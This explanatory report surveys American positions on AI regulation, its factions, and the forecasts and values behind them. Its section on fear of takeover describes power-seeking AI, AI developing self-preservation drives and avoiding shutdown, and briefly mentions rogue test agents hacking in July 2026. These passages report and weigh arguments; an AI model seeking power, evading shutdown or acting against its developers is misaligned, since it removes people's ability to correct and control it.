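# Why people support or oppose AI regulation: fears, values and political loyalties

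## The positions people take on AI regulation and what could explain them

AI regulation consists of the laws and government orders that control how companies, public agencies and individuals build, sell and use artificial intelligence. It covers everyday products, such as chatbots that children talk to and software that ranks job applicants, as well as the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. Most American voters say they want more regulation. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy, and a December 2025 Navigator Research poll in which support for more regulation led by 48 points.

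Majorities of that size include people with very little in common. A father who worries about his daughter's chatbot and an engineer who expects AI to escape human control can both tell a pollster that they want regulation, yet disagree about specific bills in Congress. Opponents differ just as much: one expects rules to slow the country in its competition with China, another distrusts the officials who would enforce them, and another owns shares in AI companies. A driver is whatever moves a person towards a position on AI regulation. These drivers may grow out of one worldview, a general outlook on people, power and risk, or they may be separate commitments that sometimes lead to the same position.

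### The main policy positions

Eight positions cover most of the American debate.

- An international ban or pause on superintelligence: governments would agree to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields.
- Licensing of the most capable models: a developer would need a government's permission before training or releasing one.
- Company liability: a company would have to pay for harm that its AI system does.
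- Transparency rules: developers would publish their safety plans and test results, admit outside auditors and report serious incidents.
- Antitrust: governments would use competition law to block mergers among dominant AI companies, restrain them or break them up.
- Limits on government use: the law would restrict what police, intelligence agencies and other public bodies may do with AI, above all in watching people.
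- Preemption: a federal law or order would stop the states from making or enforcing their own AI laws.
- No new law: courts and agencies would apply existing law on fraud, discrimination and product safety, and legislators would add nothing.

Politicians combine these positions freely, and the positions do not form a single scale from lax to strict. Preemption, for example, does not have to mean deregulation. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators had a draft in September 2026 that would override state AI laws, let the federal government block unsafe models and place a duty of care on AI firms. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, so the draft combined preemption with a basis for liability and something close to licensing. The FRONTIER Act, which two House Republicans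 proposed in July with a Democrat among the cosponsors, would require large developers to publish descriptions of their models, undergo independent audits and report incidents. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), these standards would be uniform nationwide to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

A vote against such a bill is therefore hard to interpret. The voter may dislike regulation, want more of it, or want states to keep their own rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group criticized a House draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to work with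 federal agencies on national security assessments and explicitly excluded mandatory licensing before release.

### Six camps

People disagree on how many camps are fighting over these proposals. Kate Gage (2026) counts six in *The AI factions*, a guide she writes and updates for the Higher Ground Institute, which says it helps progressive organisations adopt new technology. The guide is therefore one organisation's reading of the field, from the left.

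According to Gage, the Tech Right believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation entrenches dominant companies and helps China, and that one federal law should preempt state laws. Its funding comes largely from venture capital and people at OpenAI. The AI Safety camp believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading laboratories need binding rules now. Part of this camp grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that by 2019 the movement's leading thinkers saw rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century.

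AI Ethics concentrates on bias, discrimination and other harms that AI systems already cause. It overlaps with AI Safety, but the two camps also argue with each other. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of frontier systems for at least six months. Some of the most deeply felt criticism came from people who were themselves working on AI's risks to society. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that these critics thought the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded present harms.

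Two of the camps are populist, meaning that they see politics as a conflict between ordinary people and a powerful elite. AI Populists, on the left, say the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. MAGA Populists belong to Trump's own movement, and Gage's guide describes them mainly as voters who turned against data centres and share a worry about Big Tech. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes them in more detail, calling them "Skeptics". They tend to come from the more religious and populist parts of the right. They fear for workers, children and local communities, and they fear that vast power will be concentrated in a tiny elite. They want limits on things like data centre construction and minors' access to chatbots. The guide briefly describes Gage's last camp, the Pragmatists, as people who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

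People in the same camp can support different policies. Gage's *AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the guide, records that AI Safety includes both people who want to shut down all frontier development and people who put their hopes in Anthropic, which builds frontier models. Camps with similar outlooks can also oppose each other. Leicht's *The Devil You Know* points out that safety advocates are perhaps the most pro-technology and least left-aligned of the Tech Right's opponents, yet seem to be its main target.

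Other sources divide the positions differently. The American Conservative finds three camps on the right alone, the largest of them a loose middle that is pro-business by habit and often knows little about AI. It also notes that some issues cut across the camps, including whether the government should own stakes in AI companies and whether American firms should sell advanced chips to China. *AI discourse analyzed* started from about 740 Twitter accounts and 400,000 tweets, used AI to summarise each account's views, and then grouped the summaries into five clusters, with names such as "High P(doom)ers" (people who put a high probability on catastrophe) and "Open Source Democratizers". None of the five is a populist camp. The camps differ between sources because a sample of prominent accounts in the AI conversation reflects what those accounts disagree about, while a guide for political organisers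 focuses on factions that organise.

Another difficulty with Gage's six factions, which Gage partly acknowledges, is that they answer different questions. According to the earlier edition, AI Populists start from "who has power?", while every other faction has an answer to "what is AI?" One person can answer both, for example by expecting a catastrophe and also thinking that the laboratories' owners are too powerful. The map shows who works with whom, but it can't show whether the underlying beliefs go together.

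The camps also use the same words to mean different things. According to Gage's earlier edition, AI Safety uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, AI Ethics uses it to mean preventing bias and discrimination, and the MAGA camp uses it to mean protecting children. The Tech Right sees the word as a cover for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, often to keep out rivals. The venture capital firm a16z uses "democratize AI" to mean deregulated open-source models, while AI Populists use it to mean public ownership and access. By 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* had already compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", a phrase that everyone endorses but each side defines in its own way. If a poll finds 80% support for safe AI, or a senator promises to democratize it, we still know almost nothing about which of the eight positions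 will get support.

### Four kinds of driver

Sorting the drivers by kind helps before asking how they are related. A forecast is a belief about what will happen, and a value is a belief about what matters. An interest is what a person stands to gain or lose. A loyalty is an attachment to a party, leader or group whose side the person takes.

A fear usually combines a forecast and a value. Fear of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's will, requires both the forecast that this could well happen and the value that people ought to stay in charge. Someone who rejects either one won't have the fear. A position on a law also depends on a forecast about what the law would do. Someone can accept every warning about frontier models and still oppose licensing because they expect the licensing office to serve the companies it licenses.

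Interests are easiest to see where they divide natural allies. Gage's earlier edition notes that building trades unions resist calls for a moratorium because they want the construction jobs that data centres bring, while a big teachers' union helps fund a campaign against the industry. Loyalties can also conflict. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes Humans First, a group with Tea Party roots that protests against data centres although President Trump champions them. Its spokesman, a Trump surrogate in 2016, said he was loyal to Trump and confident that Trump would come to see what his base wanted. People close to the administration disowned the group.

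One way to tell what explains a person's position is to ask what would change their mind. If the position rests on a forecast, new evidence about AI should change it. If it rests on an interest, a change of employer should, and if it rests on party loyalty, a reversal by the party should. A position based on values would survive all three. This test is hard to apply because nearly everyone gives a forecast as their reason, whatever actually moves them. For example, a firm that would profit from federal preemption argues that fifty sets of state rules will slow innovation, and its managers may sincerely believe it.

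### Constraint

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, defined constraint as how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes could predict the others. For example, the observer can guess that someone who opposes expanding Social Security also opposes steeply progressive taxes. Converse also used the term in a dynamic sense, for the probability that a change in one belief will force a change in another.

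Logic explains little of why people's opinions go together. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance, yet Converse reports that Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. "Crowning postures", his term for broad premises about people and society that tie together many narrower opinions, explain more. He thought social causes explain most. People in the same position share interests, and they develop abstract reasons for opinions that suit them. Very few people build a belief system themselves. The rest receive one in "packages" and learn which opinions go together, often without learning why.

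Converse then compared 1958 candidates for Congress with a cross-section of the electorate. Both groups answered similar questions on issues such as jobs, schools, housing and foreign aid, and Converse calculated how closely each pair of answers went together. A coefficient of 0 means one answer doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means the two line up perfectly.

| Average coefficient, 1958 | Candidates for Congress | General public |
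|---|---|---|
| Among domestic issues | .53 | .23 |
| Among foreign issues | .37 | .23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | .25 | .11 |
| Between issues and party preference | .39 | .11 |

The candidates' opinions on domestic policy predicted their opinions on foreign policy slightly better than the public's opinions on one domestic question predicted its opinions on another. Sometimes the public's pattern ran the other way. For example, politicians who favoured federal aid to schools tended to favour engagement abroad, but assuming the same of voters would have produced worse predictions than assuming no connection. Anyone who identifies the six camps by studying activists and donors, then expects to find them among voters, risks the same mistake.

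Converse allowed, as an exception, that ordinary people's opinions can be closely linked when every question touches a visible group they like or dislike. "Big Tech" or "tech billionaires" could well be such a group. If so, voters with no theory of AI might still give consistent answers about it.

### Three rival hypotheses

One possible explanation is that a single worldview, which Converse would call a crowning posture, underlies the fears. The obvious candidate is distrust of anyone, human or machine, who holds power that others cannot check. If this distrust explains the fears, then fear of AI takeover, fear of corporate dominance (a few AI companies or their owners holding such power) and fear of government abuse of power should rise and fall together in the same person. This should be true among Republicans, among Democrats and among people who pay no attention to politics. One latent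 factor, an unobserved trait inferred from how answers vary together, should explain much of the pattern. Persuading someone to adopt one of the fears should also raise the others a little.

If people's commitments on AI are separate, we can't predict what they think of the police using AI from whether they fear AI takeover. Greater fear of AI companies might even go with less fear of the state, because people may trust the state to restrain the companies. Alliances would last about as long as the bill that produced them. Axios reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian Republicans on surveillance. If their commitments are separate, they should divide again over a bill to license AI companies.

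The coalition hypothesis attributes the connection between fears to politics rather than psychology. Leaders bundle positions to hold their supporters together, and followers learn the bundle by cue-taking, which means adopting a position because their party or trusted leaders hold it. The fears would then go together most in people who follow politics closely and identify with a party. The bundle would differ between parties and between countries, become more consistent as leaders settled their positions, and change when leaders changed them. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, defends a similar view, expecting AI to activate existing divisions and to sort into party politics as trade and immigration did. That sorting was far from complete in August 2026, when Axios advised readers not to expect clean party platforms on AI before the elections. A weak link between party and opinion today is therefore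 only weak evidence against the coalition hypothesis, because the sorting may still be at an early stage.

Votes on bills are poor evidence of whether fears, values or political loyalties explain someone's position. Two people who both distrust unchecked power will vote differently on licensing if one thinks companies are the greater danger and the other thinks the state is. People can also take the same position for different reasons. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed an international appeal to pause superintelligence that someone who expected human extinction could also have signed. Founding Fuel's *Who Will Win the MAGA Crown?* attributes his signature to a fear of unelected corporate elites and of weakened national sovereignty.

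The fears themselves therefore have to be compared, but even a correlation between them can mislead. Some people worry about everything, and some agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Either habit would make the fears rise together even if no view about power connected them. Careless answers hide real connections. A survey that asked about AI takeover, companies and governments would also need a few questions about dangers unrelated to power, such as earthquakes or food poisoning. If fear of AI takeover were no more closely correlated with fear of corporate dominance than with fear of earthquakes, that would be strong evidence against the worldview hypothesis.

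## Fear of AI takeover

Five claims lead from a fear of AI takeover to a demand for binding law:

- AI systems may come to exceed human abilities in most fields.
- Their goals may not match ours.
- Competition stops any one developer from slowing down.
- If AI systems took power, people might never get it back.
- So only a rule that binds every developer would help.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains why some people take the claims about ability and goals seriously. Progress could speed up, because AI tools help researchers build better AI and profits pay for more research. The resulting systems would be numerous, and armies and businesses would already depend on them. Some would choose their actions to promote a goal, either because developers wanted a system they could direct toward a goal or because training happened to produce one. Money, technology and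 influence help with almost any goal, and having more of them usually helps more. Systems with quite different goals might therefore all seek power, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system would respect human beings while pursuing its goal.

In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They also point out that AI can pass through the human level very quickly. In the board game Go, programs took about a year to get from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the best.

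If an AI company stops development voluntarily while its rivals carry on, it loses its business and influence, and the danger stays about the same. Countries face the same problem. Lawsuits don't help either, because they compensate people after harm has occurred, and human extinction would leave no one to compensate.

Informed critics dispute every claim in the chain. Bales notes that returns on research may diminish, that training may give AI systems firm limits on how they treat people, and that companies may refuse to release a system without such limits. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

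How much of the chain a person accepts affects what they ask for:

| What the person believes | The demand that fits |
|---|---|
| AI may exceed human abilities, but developers will probably keep control of it | Transparency, so that outsiders notice if this changes |
| AI's goals may well go wrong, but good tests would reveal it | Licensing before training or release |
| Tests would work, but foreign rivals would ignore one country's licensing rules | An international treaty |
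| No test is reliable enough, and a single failure would be permanent | A ban, at least until the science improves |

Real positions fit the table only roughly. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a weaker restriction in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want laboratories to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

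Believing that AI will become very capable does not by itself commit a person to much. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years, but he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a democratic government is meant to react to what people want, not to act ahead of them. That view is reasonable if people can correct mistakes afterwards, but someone who thinks the first serious mistake could leave no chance to correct it can't accept it.

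### A threshold for supporting a rule

Support for an AI rule can depend heavily on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. Suppose a voter supports a rule if p × f × L > C, where p is the chance of catastrophe, f the share of that risk the rule removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens and C the cost of the rule. If L = 100, f = 0.2 and C = 1, the voter supports the rule when they put the chance of catastrophe above 5%.

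A voter who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% expects the rule to prevent 0.2 units of loss at a cost of 1 unit, and opposes it. A voter who puts it at 20% expects the rule to prevent 4 units of loss, and supports it. The two have identical values and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, what the rule costs and how well it works.

A ban that removed 80% of the risk but cost 20 units would have a threshold of 25%, so even the more worried voter would support the milder rule but oppose the ban. Two people in the AI Safety camp could disagree about the ban when their only other disagreement is whether p is 20% or 40%.

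People's values affect the numbers they choose for L and C. Someone who cares a lot about future generations might set L at 1,000. This lowers the threshold for the milder rule to 0.5%, and both voters then support it. Someone who values economic freedom highly might set C at 3, which raises the threshold to 15%.

People also disagree about f, which can be negative. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues this through invented stories, though its author shares the worry about extinction. In one, an engineer suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager assigns her to a minor fault covered by an outdated law. In others, regulators give computing power to defence contractors and refuse it to safety researchers, AI research moves to countries that care less about safety, and a licensing law drives out small developers and leaves the largest AI companies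 in control. The stories are only illustrations, but they show a real gap in the argument, since even a very high p doesn't justify a rule that increases the risk.

The formula also assumes that a voter can name one number for p. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that ignorance matters more here than randomness, and compares the problem to rolling a die with hidden faces. If one face certainly has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. Similarly, a voter who puts the chance of catastrophe somewhere between 1% and 20% can't use a 5% threshold to decide. Their decision then depends on a value, namely how much they want to avoid the worst case.

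### Why some libertarians want AI regulated

Libertarians normally object strongly to regulation. Some oppose it because it violates people's right to run their own lives, others because its side effects tend to do more harm than the original problem. Yet some of the people who want strict rules on frontier AI are libertarian about nearly everything else. They are probably a minority of those who want regulation because they fear AI could cause human extinction, and they tend to be technical researchers rather than policy staff.

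Libertarians who fear AI takeover can support regulation without trusting government more than they did before. Regulation predictably makes research slower and more expensive, which libertarians usually consider harmful because new technology makes people better off. But if a technology is likely to kill everyone, delaying it is a benefit. Officials can cause that delay without understanding AI or settling any question of ethics, and it only has to last long enough for researchers to solve the technical problem of making AI safe.

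Arguing that governments are clumsy will therefore not persuade these libertarians, who already agree. Warning them that regulators could become tyrants is also unlikely to work, because they doubt that researchers will solve the technical problem in time for tyranny to matter. They might change their minds if someone showed them that the risk was lower than they thought, or that a particular rule would leave researchers less time or make the technical problem harder. For example, during a pause on training large models, developers might improve their algorithms and save money for chips, then make a sudden advance when the pause ended.

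The takeover argument also applies to very few laws. A libertarian can want a worldwide moratorium on the largest training runs and still oppose rules on hiring software, because nobody expects hiring software to cause human extinction. This person could honestly answer yes or no to a general survey question about whether the government should regulate AI more.

In the invented example, a libertarian with C = 3 supports the milder rule only if p is above 15%, while other voters support it if p is above 5%. So libertarians who campaign for AI regulation will probably be more pessimistic than their allies, even if libertarians in general are no more pessimistic than anyone else. Anyone who studied only the campaigners would then see a link between libertarianism and fear of AI that doesn't exist in the wider population.

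### Why experts disagree

Actual forecasts differ by far more than 1% and 20%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The study brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were "concerned" experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions.

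The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even the larger change may have had little to do with the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

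Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The forecasts reflected broader habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived.

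The differences that Rosenberg and colleagues call worldview differences concern how the world works and how to reason about it. They don't include distrust of unchecked power, the worldview that might unite fears of AI, companies and the state.

One sceptic remarked that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy, since both are far too high. In the formula, this person considers the loss, L, so large that the dispute over its probability, p, no longer matters. If many sceptics thought this way, experts could disagree about the forecast and still agree on a law.

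Waiting for evidence may do little to resolve the disagreement. The groups' best shared test was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Both groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Past accuracy doesn't resolve the disagreement either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, in an earlier project with 169 participants, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

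Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tested whether disagreements about existential risk from AI come from forecasts or values. They used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI between 2018 and March 2026, sorting each premise as a fact, forecast, causal belief, definition or value. Then they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. In each pair they looked for root disagreements, those that didn't depend on any other. On average, 40.1% of these were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and only 11.1% about values.

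The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether people can keep AI under control, though neither thinks extinction would be acceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up, including personal assistants that would block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance if it failed.

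Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models may have missed some. But they found many more value disagreements when guests discussed AI companionship, which suggests the method can detect them. A more serious limit is that the guests mostly argued about danger, not laws. So although the study is good evidence that experts disagree about p for reasons other than values, it is much weaker evidence about why people disagree over the downsides of regulation.

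In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that people could switch off, and they thought talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The answers were linked closely enough that Field calls the two outlooks worldviews, though both are beliefs about what AI is.

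In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, which means at least 20% agreed with both. Someone can think the warnings are exaggerated and still want researchers to work on the problem, so scepticism about the warnings is a poor guide to what a person wants done.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents short readings, including some that warned of the dangers, their opinions barely changed. The sample included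 about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

### Two objections

Many critics say the fear is speculative. One of Field's respondents complained that a reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to drawing a trend line and assuming it will continue. Defenders reply that a harm without precedent can still be likely, and that we can't wait for proof when the harm is irreversible. On its own, this reply would justify restricting any technology for which someone could imagine a doomsday, so defenders also need some reason to think the probability of catastrophe isn't tiny.

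In 2023, the sceptics told Rosenberg and colleagues that demonstrations would move them more than theory, and there is more evidence of that kind now. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions hacking by hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents in July 2026. The incident makes it harder to dismiss AI that acts against its developers' wishes as science fiction, though it falls far short of seizing power over a civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this remains speculative.

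Other critics have long said that the fear distracts from harm AI already does. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) cites articles with titles such as "Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger". One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI.

The usual reply is that a society can deal with two problems at once. Some rules do address both, since an audit or an incident report can reveal discrimination as well as dangerous abilities, but others do not. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and warned against applying similar standards to technology far below that level. A legislature that followed this advice exactly would leave most biased hiring software alone. The critics are right that a law written only to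 prevent takeover may do nothing for people whom AI is harming today, though this is not evidence that takeover is unlikely.

### How much control people should keep

A public dispute in late 2026 showed that people who take the risk of AI takeover seriously can mean different things when they say humans should stay in charge.

On November 25, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) described a view that had spread among some Anthropic employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the machine is safer. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn decisions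 over to AI in "life-critical" cases. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, saying that more efficient decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He also wanted meaningful human supervision when AI helps build its successors. Axios stood by the report. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Castro suggests the executives may disagree less than their rhetoric implies.

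Mills's account of opinion inside Anthropic relies on unnamed people, and Amodei's quoted remarks were mostly about particular uses of AI, so neither establishes that the company plans to let AI govern. Williams (2026) rejects Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that support for a handover is a fair inference from Amodei's own writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours a handover. The estimate is Teslo's impression rather than a poll result, and she mentions in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier.

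Teslo shows how someone could fear AI and accept a handover. Someone building AI at a large laboratory told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying. Bales distinguishes between AI incapacitating people, which would leave them unable to build good lives, and AI disenfranchising humanity, which would take away its influence over where civilisation goes. AI could also erode that influence without seizing power, a process known as gradual disempowerment. A benevolent handover would disenfranchise everyone without incapacitating anyone. Some people who fear AI count only death and misery as catastrophe, while others also count the loss of self-government, however comfortable life might be.

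Why people oppose AI takeover affects which law they want. Someone who fears only a hostile AI may be content with a licensing office that tests whether a system is benevolent. Someone who objects to being ruled by any AI needs a limit on how powerful AI becomes, because even a benevolent superintelligence would still be a ruler. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, concludes that such limits are hard to design. In his view, every alternative to handing control to AI that he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI.

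Others have given up on control because they think losing it is inevitable. Ball told his audience at Harvard that much of the AI industry expects machines to take charge, and that this is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. For someone who shares that intuition, f in the threshold rule is zero, so they would have no reason to support any law against the loss of control, however much they feared the result.

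## Fear of corporate dominance

People can fear AI companies without expecting AI to escape human control. If a company perfectly controls a very capable system, its owners gain whatever that system can do, so solving the technical problem of control would make this fear more pressing. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, Sam Altman replied that losing control of AI was unacceptable, and that the results could also be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used it to impose a worldview on everyone else. Dan La Botz recounts the exchange in International Viewpoint's *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026).

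### How an AI company could gain power

The argument begins with the cost of building advanced AI. *Artificial Power* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, dates the problem to about 2012, when it became clear that developers could get much better models by giving existing methods more data and computing power. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta already had plenty of both, and the money to buy more. A newcomer usually has to rent computing power from one of them. The chapter *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* gives this as the reason OpenAI and Anthropic formed partnerships with Microsoft and Amazon. Developers also need computing power after training, to answer every question a user types.

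The large companies also own the products through which most people meet AI. Cloud companies upgrade their business customers to new AI features automatically and then raise the price. When the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. The institute takes this as a sign that even the most famous newcomer needs an older company's route to the public. (The judge later refused to order the sale.)

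This dependence gives companies political influence. If banks, hospitals and schools all run on one company's systems, a regulator can't shut the company down without hurting them too. Governments also want data centres, and the institute says they have granted billions of dollars in tax exemptions to attract them, partly because companies present the centres as essential to competing with China.

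AI weakens workers' bargaining power even if nobody loses a job. Employers raise wages partly because losing staff is expensive, and a worker's threat to leave is weaker once software can do some of the work. Monitoring software also lets the employer know more about each worker than the worker knows about the employer. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* concludes that workers need "countervailing power", meaning enough organised strength to bargain with employers as equals.

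The argument has a weakness in its first step, because the institute itself named six main developers in 2025, which is not a monopoly. Customers can switch between them, and OpenAI and Anthropic were newcomers not long ago. The institute replies that the competition is partly an illusion, since Microsoft backs OpenAI while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. That is a good reason to doubt that the newcomers are independent, but it doesn't show that the big companies act together.

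### AI Now's case

*Artificial Power* is the fullest statement of this view from the American left. It asks whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, joined to Microsoft's, is good for society, and argues that asking whether ChatGPT is useful is a mistake. Its answer is meant to hold even if the technology works, though it argues that the technology often doesn't.

Much of their evidence comes from older software that banks, employers and courts have used to make decisions about people. Those people often don't know that software was used, and when they do, they can't see how the decision was made or contest it. The authors also cite immigration enforcement, algorithms that set a different price for each shopper, and MyCity, a project on which they say New York City spent millions without helping the public.

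These cases show employers, police and public agencies gaining power over the people they deal with, which is slightly different from the conclusion the report draws. A small supplier could sell the same hiring software and do the same harm, and breaking up Google wouldn't help a rejected applicant. A person could accept all this evidence and want strict rules on how institutions use AI without having a view on the size of AI companies.

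In 2025 the report said that AI had no profitable uses even on the horizon, called the industry a bubble and described talk of human-level AI as a mythology that served the companies' interests. AI has become far more capable since then. This weakens the report's account of the technology but strengthens the case for its main concern, because companies with very capable systems have more power than companies with unreliable ones.

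The chapter *A Roadmap for Action* calls the dispute "a fight about power, not progress". The authors put worker organising first among their remedies. Amba Kak, one of them, says in *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy* that government policy will not work unless people build power from below. They also want a "zero trust" policy that would ban the most harmful uses outright, set rules for every stage of an AI system's life, and stop companies from evaluating their own products. Their other demands include breaking up big companies and paying for public technology.

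It also rejects the idea that AI's path is inevitable. Ball described that idea as common in the industry, and AI Now sees it as one source of the industry's power, because people don't resist what they think they can't stop.

### AI safety as a check on companies

AI Now dismisses talk of superintelligence, but another writer on the populist left has tried to connect the fear of superintelligence with the fear of corporate dominance. On November 14, 2026, the manager of Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York addressed the AI safety community on its forum, LessWrong, in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026). The manager had earlier worked for the charity GiveDirectly and now advises Guardrails Alliance. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, describes that group as a $5 million political fund backed by tech workers and unions.

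The post argues that any law that meaningfully reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also reduce AI companies' profits, so the companies will fight it. Safety advocates should expect no help from OpenAI, or from Anthropic, whose reputation as the responsible company may be only branding. One law won't end the struggle, because the technology will keep advancing for decades. Advocates will need lasting political power, which the populist left and the labour movement know how to build. Laws against other harms, such as AI that denies people health benefits or chatbots in schools, are part of the same fight because they also limit the companies and make society more resilient.

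The first step is right about a pause, which would stop companies from selling the products they most want to build, but not about every safety rule. A licence that only three companies could afford might reduce risk and raise their profits. A law that costs AI companies money also doesn't necessarily make anyone safer from AI takeover. For example, a ban on chatbots in schools would leave the most dangerous research untouched. If a government nationalised all the laboratories and kept building, private profits would disappear but the danger would remain. The two causes therefore overlap most when the demand is to stop development and least when it is to change who owns or sells AI.

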